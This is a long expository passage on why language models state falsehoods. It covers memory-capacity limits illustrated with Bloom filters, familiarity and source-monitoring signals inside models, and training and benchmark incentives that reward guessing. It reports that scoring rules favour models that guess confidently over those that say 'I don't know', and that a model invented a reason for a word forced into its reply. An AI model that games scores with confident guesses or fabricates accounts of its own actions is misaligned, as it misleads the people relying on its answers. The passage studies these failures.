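A memory can produce false alarms even when none of its items resemble each other. In 1970, Burton Bloom described such a memory, which records a set in much less space than a full list would need, and computer scientists have used it since. On the capacity view, a language model with too little room for its facts has the same problem.

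### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter consists of a row of bits, all 0 at the start, and a few hash functions. Each hash function converts a word into a position in the row, and two nearly identical words usually get unrelated positions. Adding a word sets the bits at its positions to 1. To test a word, the filter looks up its positions and returns "yes" if all of them hold a 1.

Suppose a filter has ten bits and two hash functions. Adding "bed" sets bits 2 and 7, and adding "rest" sets bits 4 and 9. Testing either word will always return "yes", because bits never change back to 0. If "sleep" gets positions 3 and 7, the result is "no", because bit 3 is still 0. But a word that was never added can also return "yes". If "copper" gets positions 2 and 9, for example, both bits are already set, one by "bed" and the other by "rest".

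The false-alarm rate depends on how full the row is. For $n$ items, $m$ bits and $k$ hash functions, it is roughly

$$F\approx\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, $F$ is about 0.8%. If the set doubles and the row stays the same size, $F$ rises to 14%.

### The cost of a fact

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out how small a memory like this can be, whatever its design. They assume a large universe of plausible statements, of which $n$, chosen at random, are facts. The memory has seen all the facts and gives every statement a score between 0 and 1. If facts are a tiny share of the universe, the smallest possible memory takes about

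$$n\cdot\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)\ \text{bits},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of scores among facts and $Q$ the distribution among non-facts. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the scores separate facts from non-facts more clearly. For a memory that only answers "yes" or "no", with miss rate $M$ and false-alarm rate $F$, it becomes

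$$\mathrm{KL}=(1-M)\log_2\frac{1-M}{F}+M\log_2\frac{M}{1-F}$$

If the memory must not miss any facts, this reduces to $\log_2(1/F)$. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits per fact, and a rate of 0.1% requires 10.0 bits. Halving the rate adds one bit per fact.

A counting argument from the 1970s explains this simplest case. If a memory accepts 1% of all statements, the probability that $n$ random facts all fall within that 1% is $0.01^n$. To have a suitable state for every possible set of facts, the memory therefore needs about $100^n$ states, or 6.6 bits per fact. A Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits for the same result. Guo and Li describe a filter that reaches the minimum, though it would be too slow to use.

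A memory that may miss some facts needs fewer bits. If it may miss 10% of them, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires 0.9 × log₂ 90 − 0.33, or about 5.5 bits per fact. With the full 6.6 bits, it could instead reduce false alarms to about 0.4%. But unless the memory rejects all the facts too, the number of bits per fact needed to reject every non-fact grows without limit as the universe grows.

### Why confident errors cost less than general doubt

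Language models can express degrees of confidence, so a model with limited memory could in principle give middling scores to everything it isn't sure of. Guo and Li show why training would discourage this. They use log-loss, the standard training penalty, which is $-\ln x$ when a fact gets score $x$ and $-\ln(1-x)$ when a non-fact does. The penalty for giving a fact a score of 0 is infinite.

Suppose the budget is 2 bits per fact, which is enough to accept every fact and only a quarter of the non-facts, since log₂ 4 = 2. The model can safely give a score of 0 to everything it rejects, because none of it is a fact. It has to give all the accepted statements the same score, because it can't tell them apart. If training weights facts and non-facts equally, the best score is 0.8, and the average penalties on facts and non-facts add up to 0.63.

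The same 2 bits would also let the model recognise only half the facts and accept just 1.6% of the non-facts. The rejected statements would then include half the facts, so the model could not safely give any rejected statement a score of 0. The best score for them is about 0.34, and the total penalty rises to 1.02. Forgetting some facts means giving almost every statement an uncertain score, which adds a larger penalty than being confidently wrong about a quarter of the non-facts.

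Guo and Li prove that the best solution always has the first pattern. All facts get one score, a share $q$ of the non-facts get the same score, and the rest get 0. With $B$ bits per fact, $q$ is $2^{-B}$. Raising the threshold for answering can't remove these false alarms without removing the facts as well. The lure theorem of Barman and colleagues gives a similar result about thresholds, but only when the lure lies among the studied items.

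The confidence of the errors depends on how heavily training weights non-facts relative to facts. If non-facts counted a thousand times as much as facts, the best shared score in the example would be 0.004 instead of 0.8. The model would still confuse the same statements, but it would assign very low confidence to all of them. So the theorem predicts confident errors only if training requires high scores for facts. Guo and Li therefore suggest putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts.

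### Random strings and ISBNs

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers (networks built on attention) to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. They used fresh random strings as the non-facts. The three models had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, or between 0.6 and 2.2 per string. Recording exactly which strings were on the list would take about 58 bits per string, far more than these models could hold.

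At every size, some unlisted strings scored as high as the listed ones whenever the listed strings' scores clustered near the top. The models needed about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for their error rates, and stored close to 2 bits per parameter. When training put little weight on the listed strings, the scores of both listed and unlisted strings spread out instead of forming tight clusters, which the theory does not predict. Guo and Li attribute this to the architecture.

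Another experiment used a smaller universe, in which the listed strings made up 0.3% of the total. When listed and unlisted strings were weighted equally, the model's error rates corresponded to a minimum of 1.6 bits per string, at which an ideal memory would accept about a third of the unlisted strings. With four times as much weight on the listed strings, the minimum fell to 1.3 bits, at which an ideal memory would accept 40%. Pressure to recognise every fact therefore made false alarms more common. The fit was worse when listed strings made up 30% of the universe, where the models used 40% to 45% more bits than the minimum.

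Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. They froze the model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on either 10,000 random 13-digit IDs or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The fake ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their form. All twelve runs were 14% to 22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between IDs and ISBNs. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't reduce the memory needed to store the facts. In one ISBN run, the adapter stored 3.4 bits per ISBN. Even an ideal memory of that size would accept about 9% of the fakes if it recognised all the real ones.

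These results fit the theory well, although every run used the same random seed. A bigger limitation is that the models trained on examples labelled as non-facts, whereas language models learn mostly from ordinary text, where false statements aren't labelled. The minimum memory for a given error rate holds regardless of how a model learned, but the pattern of confident errors may not.

### Errors with and without resemblance

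Any two statements can be swapped in Guo and Li's proof without changing the result, so resemblance plays no part in it. The similarity view predicts that a memory of the SLEEP list will wrongly accept "sleep" and reject "copper", whereas a Bloom filter may do the opposite. Moving embeddings further apart should help if resemblance causes the errors, but if the memory is full, false alarms will fall only if it gets more bits per fact or misses more facts. One could compare the two views by checking whether the random strings a model wrongly accepts share more letters with the listed strings than the random strings it rejects.

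Goswami, Pagh and colleagues (2016), in *Distance Sensitive Bloom Filters Without False Negatives*, study filters that test whether an item is close to anything in the set. Earlier designs could make both kinds of error, rejecting items that were close and accepting items that were not. Goswami and colleagues calculate how much space a filter needs if it must never reject a close item.

*Practical Near Neighbor Search via Group Testing* (2021) explains one of the earlier designs, which replaces the scrambling hash functions with locality-sensitive ones that tend to give similar items the same position. The filter has several rows of bits, each with its own hash function. Adding an item sets one bit in every row to 1, and a test returns "yes" if enough rows have a 1 at the tested item's position.

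Suppose there are ten rows, a "yes" requires matches in at least eight, and the probability that two words share a position in any row equals their cosine similarity. If the filter holds only "sleep", it accepts "bed" (similarity 0.96) 99% of the time and "copper" (0.28) 0.1% of the time. If it holds ten words that each have a similarity of 0.28 to "copper", and their matches are independent, it accepts "copper" 99% of the time. As the filter fills up, it starts to produce false alarms for distant items as well as close neighbours.

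Something similar may happen inside language models. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and found three that detect whether a word has already appeared in the context. One wrongly flagged 63% of new words as repeats when the context held 5 different words, and all of them when the context held 50. The other two wrongly flagged at most 4%, even with 180 different words. All three gave more false alarms when a new word resembled one in the context. Their false alarm rates were 37%, 58% and 85% at a cosine similarity of 0.9, and close to zero at 0.4.

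Balogh reports that the least accurate head fits Bloom's formula perfectly, but the fit uses only five data points, three of which are at 100%. The two more accurate heads do not follow the formula at all. The effect of resemblance is better supported, with 1,284 measurements, but it concerns context memory, while Guo and Li's theorem is mainly about facts stored in the weights.

Limited space can also, by itself, cause false recall of things that resemble what was stored. *Optimal forgetting* models human memory for word lists with a network that compresses a text into a small code and then reconstructs the text. A code too small for 15 separate words may still have room for their theme, and a list reconstructed from the theme is likely to include "sleep" even if the original did not. This error requires the words to share a theme. Guo and Li's facts share none, so any falsehood can be a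 false alarm.

### How well real facts fit the theorem

Most real facts do have some pattern. A person has exactly one birthday, so a memory can store the date in log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits and rule out the other 364 dates without any false alarms. The memory needed to avoid false alarms grows without limit only if the number of possible falsehoods does too. The theorem therefore applies poorly to questions about the birthdays of known people, but better to questions about whether a person, book or court case exists. The number of plausible case names like *Varghese* is unlimited, and a model can reject them reliably only if it has a good record of the real ones.

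Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the theorem to a world with both rules and arbitrary facts. (Guo is the same researcher in both papers.) A rule might be that a father's mother is a grandmother, which lets a model work out many facts it has never seen. But the model also has to store the rules. If it retains $C$ bits about its training data and recognises all $n$ arbitrary facts, its false-alarm rate for them is at least

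$$F\ge 2^{-(C-C_{\text{rules}}-C_{\text{sample}})/n}$$

The model needs at least $C_{\text{rules}}$ bits to store the rules and at least $C_{\text{sample}}$ bits to remember which examples happened to be in its training set. With 3 bits per fact and no other demands, the rate is at least 12.5%. If the rules take one of those bits, the minimum doubles to 25%.

Xu and colleagues then trained transformers on made-up family-style relations. Given the same amount of training data, models that had to learn more rules accepted more false statements, though the effect was smaller in larger models. The formula doesn't predict how training will divide the space between rules and facts, and the experiments didn't measure this division directly.

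Guo and Li's theorem also assumes a closed world, in which the memory is given every fact and can treat everything else as false. In reality, a statement missing from the training data may still be true. The closed world makes the task easier, so the theorem's errors are in addition to those caused by ignorance. A separate statistical argument, based on facts that appear only once in the training data, is meant to estimate the errors caused by ignorance.

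The hardest assumption to defend is that large models are short of space. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. If it used all those bits for facts, it could recognise more than 400 million facts with a false-alarm rate of one in a billion.

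Guo and Li reply that only a small part of this capacity is available for arbitrary facts. Training methods discourage pure memorisation, and grammar and other regularities take up space first because they reduce the training penalty more. Their adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth of what the small transformers stored. But an adapter can only make limited changes to a frozen model, so this low figure may not apply to full training.

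How much a model stores also depends on how often each fact appears in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model can therefore fail to store rare facts long before its weights are full.

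This complicates the interpretation of an experiment in *The Cost of Compression* by Wang, Xu and Guo (2026; a different Xu and Guo). They used adapters to teach Qwen3-8B a random digit for each of many made-up names. With 512 names, the model gave the wrong digit 2% to 5% of the time. With 8,192 names, it was wrong 70% of the time with the smallest adapter, 38% with the middle one and 11% with the largest. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to storing too many facts in too little memory. But 8,192 random digits contain only about 27,000 bits, and even the smallest adapter had around three million trainable parameters. The model also saw each fact only about 20 times, so the errors may be due to too little training rather than too little memory.

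Their results do support the idea that patterns save space. The model got 45% wrong when 8,192 questions had independent answers, and 9% wrong when about 820 digits determined all the answers.

To store some facts perfectly and abstain on the rest, a model with too little memory would need to distinguish the facts it had stored from those it hadn't. Wang and colleagues give the model this information in their main theorem without counting it toward the memory limit, but in practice it takes memory too. Deciding whether a question is one of the stored ones is the same problem that a Bloom filter solves, and it has the same memory requirements.

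*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a shortage of space. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But when asked without the passage, and without reasoning first, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

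A high rate of storage doesn't contradict Guo and Li, since their ideal memory also retains every fact. The completion test counts hits and doesn't measure how many falsehoods the models would accept. Its results do suggest that lack of space explains few of the wrong answers about well-documented subjects. The capacity view is more plausible for facts that appear in training only a few times, such as the details of an obscure court case.

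## The monitoring view: the judgement of familiarity goes wrong

An accurate memory can still lead to a false report if the person misjudges where it came from. Making that judgement is called source monitoring. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone who remembers a knife at a crime scene and may have seen it there or heard about it later. It also gives everyday examples, such as telling a joke to the person who told it to you.

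On the monitoring view, false recall occurs when a person or model misjudges what is in memory, even if the memory holds everything it should.

### Source monitoring in people

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argued that memories don't come with a label giving their source. People infer the source from cues such as how vivid a memory is and how well it fits what else they know. The inference is usually right, but when it fails, a witness may report something they read in a newspaper as something they saw, or a writer may present someone else's idea as new.

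Psychologists have deliberately produced such errors with words that appear in the instructions for a memory test. Participants have read these words, but not on the list they are asked to remember. In six experiments, people made twice as many false alarms to words from the instructions as to ordinary lures. The effect persisted when the experimenters made the listed words easier to remember, and even when they warned participants about the instruction words. It shrank only when something distracted participants between reading the instructions and studying the list.

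Warnings do help with lists like the one for SLEEP. Westerberg and Marsolek, in *Do instructional warnings reduce false recognition?*, cite earlier experiments in which warned participants made fewer false alarms to the missing word. Perhaps people can work out which word a list is built around and reject it, but have no such clue for a word from the instructions.

Miller and Wolford pointed out that the usual experiments with such lists lack a control, because they don't measure how often people would call "sleep" old if it had been on the list. Suppose the answer were 95%. With 72% false alarms when the word is absent, d′ would be about 1.1, so people would have a fairly good memory of whether they had heard "sleep" but would be using a very low threshold for calling it old. Psychologists similarly disagree about why people make fewer of these errors after studying what is distinctive about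 each word. It may give them better memories, or it may make them demand more detail before they say "old".

### Directions for known and unknown names

Language models have a familiarity signal that researchers can find and change. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

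They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. For each feature, they calculated

$$s=f_{\text{known}}-f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. A perfect detector of known names would score 1. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The signal can therefore be quite precise, although models also falsely recognise some invented names.

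To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was answering:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal activity at a token, $d$ is the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Pushing the smaller Gemma model towards "unknown" made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Pushing towards "known" reduced refusals only slightly, though it did get the model to invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

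This is good evidence that the "unknown" signal can make the model refuse, and weaker evidence that a false "known" signal makes it invent answers. The pushes were about twice as large as the model's normal activity, so they may exaggerate the signal's ordinary effect. The effects were also smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" direction weakens the attention heads that fetch facts about a name. This complicates the monitoring view, because a wrong judgement of familiarity can interfere with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

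### A refusal that recognition switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built a copy of the model out of millions of features they could interpret, followed the connections between those features, and tested the results on the original model.

One example is Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When the model continues a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, it writes "pickleball". When a user asks the same question in a chat, it writes that it is sorry but has no record of him. The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default in every chat. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them,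 and the model answers "basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues reproduced both kinds of error. When they turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned down the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy didn't write it. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model said it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

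Karpathy's name activated several of the same features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and these features suppressed the refusal. Turning them down far enough brought the refusal back. None of these features was active for Batson, and turning them on made the model invent an answer.

The model correctly recognised Karpathy's name but wrongly treated that familiarity as a sign that it could answer this particular question. The monitoring view therefore explains why the model named a paper at all instead of refusing, as it did for Batson. The similarity view doesn't explain that, but it can explain why the model chose that title, since Karpathy and the paper belong to the same field.

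How often this happens is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they estimate it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features by large amounts, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their account is probably missing parts of the mechanism.

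### Familiarity and reliability

Answering whenever something seems familiar would do little harm if familiarity were a good guide to accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether it is, using four models from the Polish Bielik family with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models had to say in one sentence who or what each of several hundred names referred to. A third of the names were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third made up.

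Brzezinka measured the models' internal activity before they produced any of the answer, including how widely the activity was spread across the network. For a randomly chosen pair of one famous name and one made-up name, such measures rank the two correctly at least 95% of the time, even in the smallest model, compared with 50% by chance.

The answers were much worse. The smallest model could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it got most of the famous ones wrong. Brzezinka took five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted an athlete as correct only if all five passed. From the smallest model to the largest, the totals were 0, 2, 10 and 19. This scoring also penalised some answers that were cut short, and more lenient scoring gave totals of 6, 16, 24 and 33. A typical error was to give a real athlete a title they had never won.

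The models also failed to act on the signal they had. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented people, and they refused only twice and hedged once.

A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), separates the familiarity signal from the decision to refuse. It tested twelve models from four families and found signals in every family that distinguished real Polish names from made-up ones. Only one model, Gemma-4-12B, regularly refused to answer. In that model, changing a single direction at one layer could increase refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, or reduce refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. This is stronger evidence than the Gemma 2 experiment provided that a false sense of familiarity can lead a model to invent an answer, because the push towards "known" removed every refusal about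 unknown names.

In Bielik-11B, the signal also rose with a name's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The share of correct answers rose too, from 6% for the least viewed tenth of names to 68% for the most viewed tenth. Familiarity still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for popularity, so developers can build detectors on it. But a model that treats every familiar name as safe will still produce many confident errors.

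The results also show that "the familiarity check fails" can describe two problems. For Karpathy, the familiarity signal was active although the model lacked the details. For Bielik's invented athletes, the signal correctly marked them as unfamiliar, but the model answered anyway. Training could fix the second problem without improving the model's memory.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

The monitoring view also predicts that a model will sometimes give a wrong answer without detecting the error, even though it has the right one. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't produce it, but they know that something is missing, and they often get the first letter right. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar state in six open models by giving each one 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asking for the word.

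One definition described the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, yet it correctly picked "unilateralism" from four options, whatever order they came in. When told that the word began with u, it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 tries. It never did so without the letter or with a wrong one. Given the option of reporting that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it still answered "isolationism".

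Such persistent failures occurred for about 15% to 29% of the English definitions and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, depending on the model. Among the failures with a clear result on the multiple-choice test, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words was about 11 to 1 in English and 5 to 1 in Chinese.

Multiple-choice results look more impressive than they are, because a model can work out which option fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition, models chose the wrong word 28% to 41% of the time. The first-letter test is stronger evidence. Giving the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points in English compared with trying again, and giving the first character raised it by 30 points in Chinese. But a letter also narrows the search, so the experiment can't fully separate remembering a word from finding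 one that fits both clues.

The models' claims to have a word on the tip of their tongue didn't distinguish words they could recognise from words they couldn't. Their stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing failed from successful attempts, although signals inside the models did distinguish them. In the case of "unilateralism", the model failed to retrieve a word it could recognise, a fault in recall, and then gave no sign that "isolationism" might be wrong, a fault in monitoring.

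In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the right answer inside models that gave a wrong one. They asked whether the error arose at the readout, the step that turns information inside the model into its answer. They tested eight models with up to eight billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions each. One method was to apply the readout early, to the middle layers. In 23% to 42% of failures, the first token of the right answer scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type.

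Three ways of reading the middle layers agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so it isn't clear how many answers were available. Ruscio and Thompson also strengthened the right answer at the last step to the level typical of questions the model gets right. This corrected the first token in 83% to 92% of failures, but the complete answer in only 30% to 38%. The edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, and it worked no better when the answer had been readable in the middle layers. It therefore shows that weak support at the last step is enough to cause an error, but not that the model already had the answer.

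Better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson copied internal activity from the successful attempt into the failed one, before the last quarter of the layers. This corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the activity came from a different question. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs, but these failures can't have come from facts the model never stored. Researchers have studied the same distinction between lost and unused information for near-duplicates, using the N-back task, which tests recognition of whether an item matches one from a few steps earlier.

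### Did the model mean to say it?

The closest equivalent of human source monitoring in language models is distinguishing words the model generated from words it didn't. Some interfaces let a user write part of a model's reply, called a prefill, so the model's turn can contain words it didn't generate.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine Claude models could tell replies they had intended from accidental ones. Each model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

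A model could do this in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out whether "bread" was a likely answer, or it could use traces of what it had been about to say, which attention can retrieve from earlier in the context. To find out which it does, Lindsey changed the traces but not the text, using a method called concept injection. This method adds a pattern of activity associated with a concept to the model's activity at chosen tokens. Lindsey injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced reply.

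Claude Opus 4.1 then claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. In this example, it then called its own reason bizarre and backed away from the claim. In another, the reason was more plausible and the model stuck to it. Like Henry, the patient who explained his four children by saying they were adopted, the model defended a false belief about its own past with an invented detail.

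Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and counted how often the model disowned the forced word. Several controls rule out simple explanations:

- Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect than injecting the matching one, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.
- Injecting the matching concept after the forced word didn't have a similar effect, so the timing matters.
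- Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the injection hadn't simply overwritten it.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Many other models showed it too, but less often. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest effect across the layers and strengths tried, which probably makes the ability look more dependable than it is. The count of disowned words also leaves out cases like "bread", where the model claimed the word and then expressed doubt.

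Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and writes that failures are the norm. The best-known figure comes from a different test, in which a model had to notice that someone had injected a concept and then name it. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. False alarms were rare, and the 2025 web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports none in 100 trials without an injection for any of the publicly released models. All nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

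Researchers dispute whether any of this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without directly changing its internal activity. Four open models often reported this as an injection, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. They may have detected that something was unusual but not what caused it.

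*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) provides similar evidence. In tests with 821 concepts, Qwen and Llama models often noticed that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. This resembles familiarity without recollection in people, who may be sure they have met someone before but not remember where.

The prefill result also has a modest explanation, which doesn't require the model to remember an intention. The injection may make "bread" seem like a natural response to the sentence, and the model may then report any natural response as intended. That would still be source monitoring in Johnson and colleagues' sense, since people also judge where a memory came from by how well it fits.

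A model's answers may also understate what it can detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that information about an injection appeared in the middle layers of Qwen-32B and then weakened in the final layers, before the model answered.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar gap between what models detect and what they report. Five open chat models were more certain about the next token when reading their own responses than when reading other models' responses to the same questions. The difference was largest in models with around 70 billion parameters and nearly absent in those with about two billion. Larger models therefore react to their own writing without being asked about it. Models can also report a prefill when asked, but they do so through a different mechanism that operates only just before they have to judge. As a result, a model can process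 a word as foreign and still claim to have chosen it.

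## The incentive view: training rewards a confident answer

The Bielik models made up careers for athletes even though their internal activity marked the names as unfamiliar. On the incentive view, models do this because training rewards an invented answer more, on average, than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

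Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two steps. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They prove that a model that does this well will state some falsehoods, even if the text contains none. Post-training then turns the model into a chatbot. They argue that this stage leaves many of the errors in place because the usual tests reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

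The proof is about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. Birthdays are a good example, since knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next one. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as

$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{S}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the training text states a fact of this kind and $S$ is the number of facts it states exactly once. Suppose the text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two people with short obituaries once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

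This number matters because, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample that consists of things seen only once is a good guide to how often the next thing will be new. If we remove one of the ten mentions at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that it was the only mention of that person, so the remaining text doesn't contain the birthday. So if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, roughly 20% of their questions will be about someone the model has never read about. (Ten mentions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same logic applies to ten million.) If the model guesses among 365 dates, it will almost always be wrong. It may remember both obituaries perfectly and still make these errors, because they concern people who weren't in the text.

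The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know". But text that mentions a birthday usually gives the date, so a model that kept writing "I don't know" would imitate its training text poorly. Kalai and colleagues formalize this point with a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. For the weaker form, they take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above some threshold (1/364 for birthdays) and compare how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training distribution. The difference is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, the model could reduce its training penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down, so pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

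The theorem then puts a minimum on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\mathrm{err}\ge \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million mentions and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million mentions it is about 8%, so the guarantee is weak for small collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the minimum much. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had a simpler version without questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

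The proof relates a model's errors in recalling facts to its errors in recognizing true statements. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of birthday questions and spreads its guesses evenly over the year for the rest. The same model is then used to judge statements about birthdays, half of them true and half false, and a statement is accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. The model correctly rejects all the false statements. But it also rejects the true ones about people it has never read about, because it gives each of their possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. Those make up 20% of the true statements, or 10% of the whole test. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model errs at least about twice as often when it writes as when it judges. In this example, that means an error rate of at least about 20% when writing, which matches the share of questions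 on which the model guesses.

Confabulation is still avoidable in a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood, though it wouldn't be calibrated in their sense. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it. The singleton rate is therefore a prediction about base models, which have only been pretrained. People also don't ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If they ask about obscure people more often, even a base model will do worse than its singleton rate suggests.

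These errors would occur even with unlimited memory, because the missing facts were never in the text. They add to the errors that Guo and Li trace to limited memory.

### Why guessing survives later training

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, abstaining is never the best policy, because even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

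Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions, and both know 70 of the answers. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 30. The other guesses and gets 6 of them right, so it scores 76 to the first model's 70, despite giving 24 false answers. If developers choose between versions of a model by such scores, they will tend to choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the exception, WildBench, another model grades answers on a scale, and under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

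Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

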